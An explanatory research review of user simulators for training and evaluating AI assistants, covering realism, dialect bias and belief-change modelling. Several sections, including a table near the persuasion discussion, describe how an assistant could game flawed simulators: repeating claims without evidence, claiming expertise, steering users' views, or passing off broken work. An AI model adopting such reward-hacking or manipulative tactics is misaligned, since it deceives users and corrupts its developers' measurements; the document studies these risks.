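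The result is encouraging for simulators that learn from real conversations, but the test covered only one kind of bad assistant, which was openly unhelpful in a way its users could notice. An assistant that exploits its users might be charming, and the test doesn't show how the simulators would respond to that. Meshi and Goldman also say that nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator has to be to train a good assistant.

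A language model judged the simulated shoppers' frustration, which is hard to do from a transcript. The judge's satisfaction scores for conversations with human shoppers had a rank correlation of only 0.165 with the shoppers' own reports, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Other people who read the conversations did no better, at 0.155, but they agreed fairly well with the judge, at 0.579. The judge and the human readers probably relied on the same outward signs and missed much of what the shoppers felt. A reward based on such a judge would favour conversations that look satisfying to an onlooker, even when the user is disappointed.

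### Which people simulators misjudge

The comparisons so far have treated people as one group. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do shop tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the assistant. They first tested the effect of changing the simulator. Across all 115 shop tasks, the assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of over three points, so the exact size of the nine-point difference is uncertain.

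For the human study, the researchers chose 18 tasks, three for each possible success rate over five runs with a simulated customer (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). The assistant's average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with American participants. These averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The assistant succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The average error, ignoring its direction, was 15.1 percentage points.

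Some of this error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. When an agent fails a task in all five runs, the result is partly bad luck, and the agent would probably do better on another five runs even with the same simulator. This makes the result for the hardest tasks less striking, but it doesn't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, which ends below the overall average.

The error was larger for some groups of people than for others.

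| Participants | Assistant's success rate | Average error of the simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, with success rates of 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Success rates did not differ significantly between the countries. If simulated customers all write much the same English, the reward won't fall when an assistant serves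 other speakers badly, so training may favour an assistant that understands only that English.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to judge who caused each failure. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones, citing causes such as misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. Simulated customers follow their instructions more exactly, so they may reward an assistant for acting on the first request without checking what the customer wants.

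### Realistic wording and accurate outcomes

A simulator can sound human and still mispredict how a conversation will end. The outcome often depends on a few decisions, such as whether the user notices a mistake, gives a missing detail, accepts a poor answer or leaves. If the assistant chooses the wrong flight and the simulated user answers "ok", the one-word reply sounds human, but the task fails. Another simulated user might reject the flight in a stiff, wordy paragraph that no customer would write, and the assistant could then correct its mistake.

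The shopping simulators show that simulated users can make reasonable decisions but express them in unnatural language. Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier that told their simulated conversations from human ones with 99% accuracy. A much simpler program that used only single words and pairs of words reached 92%. The fine-tuned simulator had reacted sensibly to the bad assistant, but the main classifier recognised it as easily as the others.

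UserLM-8b has nearly the opposite problem. A commercial detector of AI-written text gave its opening messages an average 80% likelihood of being human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. But UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. Zhou and colleagues found that it put 4.8 order numbers and similar details in each message, nearly twice as many as people, and that it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The benchmark may have been a poor fit for UserLM-8b, because a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions and the model was trained to work from loose summaries of what a user wanted.

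The best-known result about UserLM-8b comes from Naous and colleagues, who had simulated users ask GPT-4o for help with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. GPT-4o's average score was 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure a more realistic estimate of how GPT-4o performs with real users. UserLM-8b behaved more like real users in some ways, since it repeated itself, left out optional details, and varied the length of its conversations. But it also added demands that were not in the original task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%).

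No people attempted those 65 tasks, so the true figure could be above or below 57.4%. A low score alone isn't evidence that a simulator is realistic. In the τ-bench study, all four simulators that developers had fine-tuned to act like users or sound human, including UserLM-8b, lowered the assistant's success rate below the 63.6% it achieved with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complex instructions. Such a simulator may make tasks harder without behaving more like a person, and training with it could reward an assistant for coping with confusion that real users rarely cause.

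### How much user profiles help

The best evidence in favour of simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). In 909 conversations, 107 people worked with nine assistants on either a mathematics problem or a document such as an email or a blog post, and rated the assistants from 1 to 10. *SimulatorArena* then tested whether the assistants would rank in the same order when GPT-4o played the users and a second copy of GPT-4o gave the ratings.

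With a basic prompt that asked it to think before replying, the simulated student wrote about 90 words per message, while real students wrote about 16. The researchers then gave the simulator a profile of each real user, with traits such as message length, feedback style and prior knowledge. With the best profile for each task, messages became much shorter, and the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. When GPT-4o rated the original human conversations, the correlation for tutoring was 0.83, so using simulated students instead of real ones lowered it by only 0.06. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a human one.

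These results support using profiled simulators to compare existing assistants, at least on these two tasks. They give weaker support for using the simulators in training, partly because GPT-4o wrote each profile after reading the conversation that the simulator would replay. A profile may therefore include reactions to the original assistant, the problem that Tennenholtz and colleagues warned about. The correlations also come from averages over groups of conversations, and a rank correlation doesn't change if the simulator adds two points to every assistant's rating. Most importantly, none of the nine assistants had trained against the simulator, so it could rank all of them correctly and still misrank an assistant that had learned to exploit it.

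The full user profile worked best for documents, but a profile of only how the user interacts worked best for tutoring. As the researchers added information to the profile, the simulator followed the instructions about interaction less closely. If it accepts bad suggestions that the user in the profile would push back on, it will reward an assistant for making them.

### Can the tests catch a bad simulator?

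Developers choosing a simulator need a test that detects the errors that matter. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked existing tests by deliberately damaging a simulator in ten ways, such as making it pursue the wrong goal, stop too early or approve broken work. They replayed real sessions with the normal and damaged simulators and scored both with three existing sets of tests, one adapted from *SimulatorArena*. They counted a fault as detected if at least one test in a set gave the damaged version a reliably lower score.

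The three sets detected six, five and six of the ten faults. None detected when the simulated user favoured one assistant, even though this changed the assistants' scores and rankings. The sets' combined scores were higher for simulated users instructed to accept broken work than for normal ones. A developer who relied on those scores could pick a simulator that rewards an assistant for delivering broken work.

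The researchers' own set of tests detected all ten faults, but they designed it after seeing what the other tests missed, and it may do less well on faults they didn't think of. It checks whether simulated users rank assistants correctly, behave like real users on average, and each keep to the goals, constraints and character of the person they represent. In a comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions in 23 languages, none was best at all three. The one from *SimulatorArena* ranked the assistants most accurately, while the researchers' own profile-based simulator matched users' behavior most closely.

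## Do simulated users change their minds as people do?

Most persuasion experiments measure people's beliefs only before and after a conversation. A simulated user could match people on both measurements and still respond to the wrong messages in between. An assistant trained with that simulated user would learn to send those messages. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their belief after every message and used the same measure on three simulated users. They call this method PersuasionTrace.

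### Beliefs after every message

A participant in PersuasionTrace first rates their agreement with a proposition, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5, whose instructions allow it to lie, then argues for the proposition if the rating is 50 or lower and against it otherwise. In the standard version it sends four short messages, and the participant gives a new rating after each one and another at the end.

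Moore and colleagues analysed 255 conversations, each with a different participant in the United States. Some participants discussed a decision in their own lives, and others held the conversation aloud. In both of these versions and the standard one, participants moved further towards GPT-5's side than a control group did. The control group was only nine people, who chatted about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

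A clustering program used the ratings to divide the 84 participants who had discussed the social media proposition into two groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 44 people in the first group ended only 0.04 closer to GPT-5's side on average, while the 40 in the second moved by 0.44. The second group moved a long way early on and then drifted part of the way back.

A program set to find two groups will always find two, and these differ mainly in how far people moved, so they may not be distinct kinds of people. Still, a simulator that always moved by the overall average of about 0.23 would match neither group well. It would also reward an assistant for continuing to press people who in reality barely move.

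### A persuader with no arguments

Moore and colleagues then replaced the human participants with simulated ones. The first simulator was a plain language model, told to reply as the participant and report its current agreement as a number. The second added several related beliefs to the prompt. The third kept its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a small probability model outside the language model.

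To test whether the simulators responded to arguments at all, Moore and colleagues built a naive persuader that gives no reasons. Whatever the simulated user writes, it sends the same sentence every turn, either "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. They measured how far each simulator's beliefs moved with this persuader and subtracted how far they moved with GPT-5, using the same propositions, sides and starting beliefs.

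The plain language model moved 0.076 further for the naive persuader than for GPT-5, and the model with information about related beliefs moved 0.098 further. The Bayesian network moved 0.069 less for the naive persuader than for GPT-5. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the plain model went from 0.027 to 0.030 after GPT-5's arguments, and from 0.027 to 0.92 after four restatements.

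In that example, the paper describes the persuader as opposing the proposition, so the simulated user moved away from what it was told, unless the numbers measure agreement with the persuader's side. The test ignores direction, so it would count that as movement too. In either case, a bare sentence had a very large effect, though arguments had almost none.

An assistant trained with a simulated user who is persuaded by repetition could learn to assert claims instead of supporting them. If a simulated programmer accepts "this code works" after hearing it a few times, the assistant has less reason to fix the code.

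The plain simulators also moved more easily in one direction than the other. Moore and colleagues paired conversations with mirrored starting beliefs, and the persuader argued for a proposition in one and against it in the other. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, the simulator with related beliefs in its prompt went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued in favour. When it started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued against, it didn't move. An assistant rewarded for agreement would earn more reward by pushing such users towards supporting voting rights, whatever the merits of the case.

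The researchers ran the naive persuader and five recent language models against all three simulators, with 405 conversations for each pairing. The naive persuader came second of six with the plain simulator, first with the simulator that had related beliefs in its prompt, and last with the Bayesian network. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive with the Bayesian network than with the other two. A developer picking the best persuader or training one would therefore get a different result depending on the simulator.

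| Measure | Plain language model | Language model with related beliefs in its prompt | Bayesian network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra movement for restatement, compared with GPT-5 | +0.076 | +0.098 | −0.069 | Not measured |
| Average gap between arguing for and against | 0.154 | 0.236 | 0.077 | Not measured |
| Rank of the naive persuader among six | 2nd | 1st | 6th | Not measured |
| Human-likeness, scored by a language model (0–100) | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
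| Error in predicting individual people | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1429 | 0.1507 |

The last column has gaps because no person talked to the naive persuader. People may well move a little when someone keeps repeating a claim, so the test can't show that the Bayesian network moves by the right amount. It is still good evidence against the two language-model simulators, since it is hard to believe that people would find four identical sentences more convincing than GPT-5's arguments.

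### How the Bayesian-network simulator works

A Bayesian network is a set of statements, each with a probability of being true, and links that specify how the truth of one affects the probability of another. For the social media proposition, the statements include claims that algorithms favour emotional misinformation and that constant scrolling shortens attention spans. One language model wrote the statements and links for 27 propositions, and another estimated how a randomly chosen American would answer them. Each network has three or four supporting beliefs.

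The simulator first uses a language model to split each incoming message into at most five claims. For each claim, the model records which beliefs it relates to, how strongly it supports the persuader's goal, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.

The second step is arithmetic. A claim that pushes a belief upwards changes its odds, the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, as follows:

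new odds = old odds × (1 + *f* × *u*)

Here *u* runs from 0 for a neutral claim to 1 for a fully supportive one. The force *f* depends on how relevant the claim is to the belief and how susceptible this simulated user is to the claim's style. With *f* = 0.3 and *u* = 1, a belief of 0.50 rises to 0.57, and a belief of 0.03 rises only to 0.04. Lifting a belief from 0.027 to 0.92 would take 23 such claims. The change also spreads through the links to other beliefs, so a claim about attention spans can shift the belief about social media.

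In the third step, a language model writes the user's reply. It receives the updated beliefs and must argue consistently with them, but it can't change them. The benefit seems to come from this separation, because the simulator that only had the network described in its prompt was influenced by restatement even more than the plain simulator was.

Some of the good results follow directly from the design. The Bayesian network resists the naive persuader largely because it was designed to discount messages without arguments. Under the instructions for splitting messages, a mere assertion doesn't count as logic, and a message without arguments should produce no claims.

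An assistant could also exploit the update rule itself. As published, the rule doesn't discount a claim that the simulated user has already heard, so an assistant might gain by repeating the same reasoned point in new words. The rule also doesn't let a belief drift back while every message pushes the same way, although this happened with many of the human participants.

The simulator may also misrepresent how people respond to appeals to authority. Each simulated user is susceptible to logic, emotion or authority, and an appeal to authority either helps or does nothing. Among the 32 people in the standard conversations, GPT-5 was slightly less persuasive when its messages relied on the speaker's credibility. Moore and colleagues found the same tendency in 750 debates from an earlier study. Both results are correlations, and the first is barely significant, but if the effect is real, the simulator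 can't reproduce it. It also doesn't model trust that builds over time or people's resistance to arguments that threaten their identity.

The evidence that the Bayesian network behaves like a person is weaker than its score of 81.3 suggests. GPT-5.4 gave that score after reading 50 conversations and their belief ratings, and nobody checked its scoring against human judgement. The human comparison reportedly used 50 conversations from a group listed elsewhere in the paper as having 32. A language model may also misjudge a user's inner state, as the judge in the *ConvApparel* shopping study did.

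In a more demanding test, Moore and colleagues started each simulator from a real person's reported beliefs and compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started in a similar position. The errors were 0.1429 for the Bayesian network, 0.1450 for the model with related beliefs, and 0.1454 for the plain model. Predicting a person's final beliefs from those of people who had started in a similar position was no more accurate, with an error of 0.1507. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot because it covers one proposition and 84 people.

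The simulator that gives in when a claim is merely repeated predicted people's final beliefs almost as well as the one that resists repetition. Both had faced GPT-5, which makes a reasonable case for its side, so the test doesn't expose a weakness that only an unusual persuader would find, and training can turn an assistant into one.

### People and models reading the same comments

GPT-5 pushed towards one side in every PersuasionTrace conversation, but people also change their views after reading mixed opinions. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reproduce this. In the study, 391 people in the UK gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. On each topic, they then read three Reddit comments,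 gave their view again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

Six language models then simulated each participant. Each model received the person's starting view, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, along with the same three comments. It then had to give the person's new view and ranking.

Five of the six models showed no detectable overall lean in either direction, but this doesn't mean they matched individuals closely, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5-mini's average answer differed from people's by 0.01 points, but its answers for individuals were off by 0.82 points on average. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, was off by 0.64 points.

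People often kept the view they started with, but those who changed sometimes moved a long way. The models changed their views more often, usually by a single step. The average change was slightly larger for the models than for people, so comparing averages alone would have missed this difference in pattern. Most of the models also gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones.

The models' rankings of the comments had almost no correlation with people's, with an average rank correlation between −0.04 and 0.02 for all six models. People disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, while each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person it was playing. An assistant that found the kind of argument a model ranks highly could use it on every persona and seem to have persuaded a varied population.

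The wording of the question also affected some models' answers. People's support for universal basic income fell by similar amounts (0.43 and 0.36) whether the statement they rated was for or against it. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated the same people, support fell by 0.54 with the favourable statement and by 0.05 with the unfavourable one. An assistant that can choose how to phrase the issue could exploit this without offering any argument.

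All of these results depended on giving the model the person's true starting view. When the six models instead predicted it from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, their predictions were wrong in aggregate, and all six models' final views also differed systematically from people's. In tests on three models, leaving out the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. A persona that specifies a user's age and temperament but not their opinion is therefore a poor basis for simulating persuasion.

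Pohl and colleagues argue that the problem could worsen over a long exchange, because the view a simulator reaches after one message becomes its starting view for the next. They call this simulation drift. The prediction is reasonable, but they haven't tested it, because their experiment covered only a single update.

### Which arguments change minds

Survey participants have little at stake in a question about penalty shootouts, whereas users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post opinions they hold and ask others to challenge them. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks it with a delta symbol. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

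Half of the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be right half the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, about 54%. Chen and colleagues measured the models' agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values from 0.079 to 0.178. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with people.

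The models had similar error rates but erred in different directions. The reported errors imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 only about a third. When Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to have the models predict, as outside observers, how the poster would react to the same replies, all eight became harder to persuade, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance rate fell to about 20%.

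Chen and colleagues also examined which features of a reply went with success. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models, but other features separated them:

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Uses different vocabulary from the original post | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
| Uses definite words such as "certainly" | Slightly more persuasive | No clear effect |
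| Uses "we" and "our" | No clear effect | Less persuasive |
| Appeals only to emotion | Succeeded 42% of the time | Succeeded 24% of the time |
| Combines logic, emotion and credibility | Succeeded 57% of the time | Succeeded 66% of the time |

The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and, in most combinations, too much to credibility, such as a claim of professional experience. The figures for emotion alone come from only about 60 replies, or about 1% of the total. The paper also concludes that models respond more than people to bullet points and similar formatting, but the estimated effects for models and people are almost the same size, and the effect for people narrowly missed statistical significance.

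Some of the models' disagreement with people is due to limits of the test. The models had no information about the posters beyond the post, and a poster may have changed their mind later in the thread without marking the first reply. No human readers attempted the same task, so it isn't clear how much better an outsider could do. The disagreement is still a practical problem for developers, because a simulated user often has just as little information about the person it represents.

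### Too easy to move, or too hard?

The plain simulator in PersuasionTrace moved toward the persuader's position after a sentence that gave no reasons, while GLM-4.7 rejected most of the replies that had changed a real person's mind. These findings are compatible because the models had different tasks. In PersuasionTrace, a model talked directly with a persuader for four turns and could report any number from 0 to 1. On the forum posts, it made one decision about one reply, under a definition that required a real change to its stated view. In the UK study, the task was to make a prediction about a described person on a five-point scale.

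The framing experiment suggests one reason for the difference. When a model plays the user, the argument is addressed to it, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it then gives way because it tends to accommodate the other speaker. Describing the same user from outside reduces this effect. This can't be the whole explanation, since GLM-4.7 was hard to persuade in the first person too.

So "too persuadable" is not a fixed property of a language model. Developers need to know how often a simulator changes its reported belief, by how much, and above all in response to which messages. Like uniformly inflated ratings, an extra shift of 0.1 after every possible message does little harm, because it doesn't change which attempt scores highest. But if the simulator's belief shifts more after a confident restatement than after evidence, an attempt that repeats its claim can score higher than one that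 supports it.

Few developers reward an assistant for changing users' beliefs, but many rewards depend on belief indirectly, because a simulated user who is convinced the problem is solved will give a better rating and ask for less. None of these studies trained an assistant, so the following tactics are inferences from the simulators' errors.

| Simulator's error | What an assistant could learn |
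|---|---|
| Moves for bare restatement | Repeat the claim and leave out the evidence |
| Moves more easily towards one side of an issue | Steer users towards that side |
| Takes a small step after almost any message | Send many weak nudges |
| Rarely makes a large change | Give up on correcting a serious mistake that the user firmly believes |
| Gives too much weight to credibility | Claim expertise or cite authorities |
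| Prefers replies close to its own wording | Echo the user and avoid new considerations |
| Gives too little weight to emotion | Ignore feelings, even where people would want them acknowledged |

A simulator that is too hard to persuade would also weaken a penalty on shifts in the user's views. For instance, if it held firm against an emotional appeal that would sway many people, the penalty would not discourage that appeal. The simulator's resistance would look safe, but the assistant trained on it could be more manipulative as a result.

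### Counting attempts instead of belief changes

Because of these errors, some evaluators have stopped relying on simulated users' beliefs. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) counts how often a model tries to persuade, whether or not it succeeds. An attempt is any content that appears intended to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions.

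Language models may not respond to persuasion as people do, and it would be unethical to test on real participants whether a model can talk them into joining a terrorist group. An attempt that fails with one person may also work on another, particularly when a model can send messages to millions of people cheaply. When a simulated user rejects a recruitment pitch, a developer therefore learns little about how the most vulnerable reader would respond.

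Kowal and colleagues' test uses a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who starts out disagreeing with a statement. The model under test is told to persuade this user over three rounds, and a separate evaluator model decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages that excluded plain refusals, and the evaluator agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time. It could not grade how strong an attempt was. On a 100-point scale it was right about 2% of the time and often gave scores such as 85, so Kowal and colleagues used only yes-or-no verdicts.

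The count of attempts depends much less on the simulated user than belief scores do. On a set of clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o's rate of attempts in the first round ranged across five evaluator models from 56% to 65% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and from 57% to 74% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The rates are similar partly because they cover only the first round, when the simulated user has contributed just an opening statement.

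The test has also revealed large differences between models. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 harmful topics, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. An update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), reports that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

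However, the models were told to persuade, so counting their attempts shows only whether they follow that instruction. An assistant that learned manipulation in training would use it without being asked. The definition also covers both a doctor's good advice and a lie, so a developer would need a further test to tell helpful persuasion from harmful. And the count can't replace a belief measure in a penalty on shifts in users' views, because it doesn't measure how much those views changed.

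### Changes that outlast the conversation

The longest conversations in these comparisons lasted about ten minutes, and the researchers took their last measurement immediately afterwards. A person may later reconsider, ask a friend or forget. Influence could also build up if someone talks to the same assistant every day and comes to trust it. The simulators represent none of this because they start each conversation with a fresh set of beliefs. Moore and colleagues list lasting change and long-term relationships among the questions for future work, along with whether persuaders that do well with simulated users also do well with people.

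These studies also measured agreement with statements rather than what people want. Someone can decide that social media harms attention and still want to use it. An assistant that gradually made a user want more reassurance, or less contact with other people, might not change the user's answer to any survey question.

PersuasionTrace came closest to studying preferences with 106 participants who each discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. Moore and colleagues tested their simulators only on general propositions, so they did not compare simulated users with people on such decisions, even over ten minutes.

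## Do gains made with simulated users carry over to people?

Developers have often tested a dialogue system on the same simulated user they trained it on. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues built three simulated users from 697 recorded dialogues with travel-booking systems, trained a flight-booking strategy on each, and tested every strategy on all three. A strategy earned points for obtaining and confirming the origin, destination, date and time, and lost a point for every action it took.

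The simplest simulator chose the user's next move from the system's last move alone. The strategy trained on it scored 129.9 when it faced the same simulator, well above the 108.2 that the best hand-written system had scored with real callers. But it scored only 62.9 with a simulator that also kept track of the user's goal. The strategy had learned to mention a detail and wait for a reply without asking for anything. The simple simulator tended to reply anyway, but the better one often said nothing, which wasted several turns. The strategies trained on the two better simulators did about as well on the simple one as the strategy trained on it.

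Switching simulators didn't expose a second fault, which was that all three strategies opened by asking for all four details at once. The hand-written systems asked for only 24% to 43% of the missing details at a time. Schatzmann and colleagues expected asking for everything at once to cause misunderstandings and make real callers more likely to hang up, but none of the three simulators reacted that way. Testing on a simulator not used in training can reveal only the errors that the simulators don't share, and this study had no live callers to reveal the rest.

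### What people preferred

Two decades later, Suh and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models and then tested with real people. All their assistants started as Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and were trained with the same judges, scoring guide and learning algorithm. In the main comparison, the simulators were all based on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and differed in how they produced the user's messages.

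| Simulator | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | Written by the role-playing model | Written by the role-playing model |
| Role-play with real openings | Taken from a real WildChat user | Written by the role-playing model |
| Role-play with personas | Taken from a real WildChat user | Written by the role-playing model, with a randomly chosen persona |
| Fine-tuned | Taken from a real WildChat user | Written by a model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages |

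The researchers recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person had help from two of three assistants at once: the original assistant before this training, one trained with the basic role-playing simulator, and one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. After each message, the participant saw both replies side by side, picked the better one and explained why. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply, for at least five turns. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants, and a tie counted as half a win.

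| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-play, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, yet people liked it no better than the original. The confidence interval is consistent with a small benefit or a small harm, but hard to reconcile with an improvement as large as the simulated one. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest gain that carried over to people, who preferred the resulting assistant about 58% of the time.

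Participants' explanations give some idea of what each assistant had learned. They liked the role-play-trained assistant for its complete drafts and clean structure, but often found that it was stiff and overused bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and better at using the context, though some found it too long or too literary. They found the original concise and direct, but said it could lose track of details from earlier in the conversation.

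### How much of the difference came from the simulator?

The human study compared three assistants, but the comparison didn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning the simulator. The basic role-playing simulator invented its opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator's conversations began with messages from real users. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator may therefore have done better partly because it practiced on real requests. The study didn't include an assistant trained with the role-playing simulator and real opening messages, which would have separated the two effects.

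The researchers tested that assistant on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations kept separate from the training data. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three judge models that took no part in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The table also includes an assistant trained without a simulator, by writing single replies to real conversations.

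| How the assistant trained | Requirements met | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no further training | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Single replies to real conversations | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Real openings alone close 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between basic role-play and the fine-tuned simulator. The fine-tuned simulator's later messages therefore still seem to matter, but the human comparison probably overstates their effect.

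Personas added little once the simulator had real openings. Suh and colleagues present the three role-playing simulators as a series of improvements, but the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real openings only 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Personas such as an impatient user or a careless typist may give the assistant less new practice than their descriptions suggest.

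A larger role-playing model didn't clearly help either. Assistants trained with the persona simulator running on the newer Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B beat the original assistant 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% when the simulator used its earlier model. The differences between these three assistants were not statistically significant. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, so most of the improvement came between 14 and 32 billion. Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator led to a higher win rate than the largest role-playing one.

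Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the same human messages. In support, they found that larger fine-tuned simulators predicted unseen user messages more accurately. But 32 billion parameters is small compared with the best current models, so a much stronger role-playing model could still do better.

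On WildBench, the assistant trained on real chat logs without a simulator beat all three role-play-trained assistants. It roughly tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, which won 50.7% of their direct comparisons. WildBench favours the assistant trained without a simulator because the test, like its training, asks for one reply to an existing conversation. In complete simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher with every simulator, by about 1 to 2 points. Still, the WildBench result suggests that training with a poor simulator can be worse than using the logs directly. The human study didn't include the assistant trained without a simulator.

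Compared with basic role-play, the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 points in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or programming. The human study covered only writing, and people asking for help with code might not have noticed any difference.

Each combination of simulator and assistant had only one training run, so the confidence intervals don't account for random variation between runs. The four simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench in a repeat with a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

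### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

Human studies are expensive, so Suh and colleagues also used cross-simulator evaluation, which tests each assistant on simulators it didn't train with. They added a second fine-tuned simulator that no assistant had trained with. They trained it on a later set of WildChat conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. None of these conversations were in the first simulator's data. The scores below are the judges' average marks, converted to a 100-point scale.

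| Simulator in the test | Original assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
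| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with basic role-play scores 88.5 with its own partner and 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. It drops 15.6 points partly because the fine-tuned simulator is harder. The original assistant, which trained with neither, also scores 7.6 points lower with it. A fairer measure is the gain over the original assistant with the same simulator. Role-play training gained 20.0 points with the familiar simulator and 12.0 with the unfamiliar one, so about 60% of the gain carried over.

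The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator kept nearly all of its gain when tested with other simulators. It scored 21.6 points higher than the original assistant with the simulator it trained with, 20.2 higher with basic role-play, and 21.7 higher with the second fine-tuned simulator. It also had the highest score in every row. This resembles the 2005 result, in which strategies trained with better simulators still worked on a poor one, but not the reverse.

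Both fine-tuned simulators learned in the same way from WildChat users, so they may share errors. The second simulator is a good test of whether the assistant depended on one particular set of conversations, but a weaker test of how it would do with people unlike those users.

More recently, *MIMESIS* (2026) trained one agent with its own learned user simulator and another with GPT-5.5, a much stronger general-purpose model, as the user, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The paper reports that the agent trained with the learned simulator was more robust. This fits the Berkeley finding that a more capable model isn't automatically a better simulated user for training.

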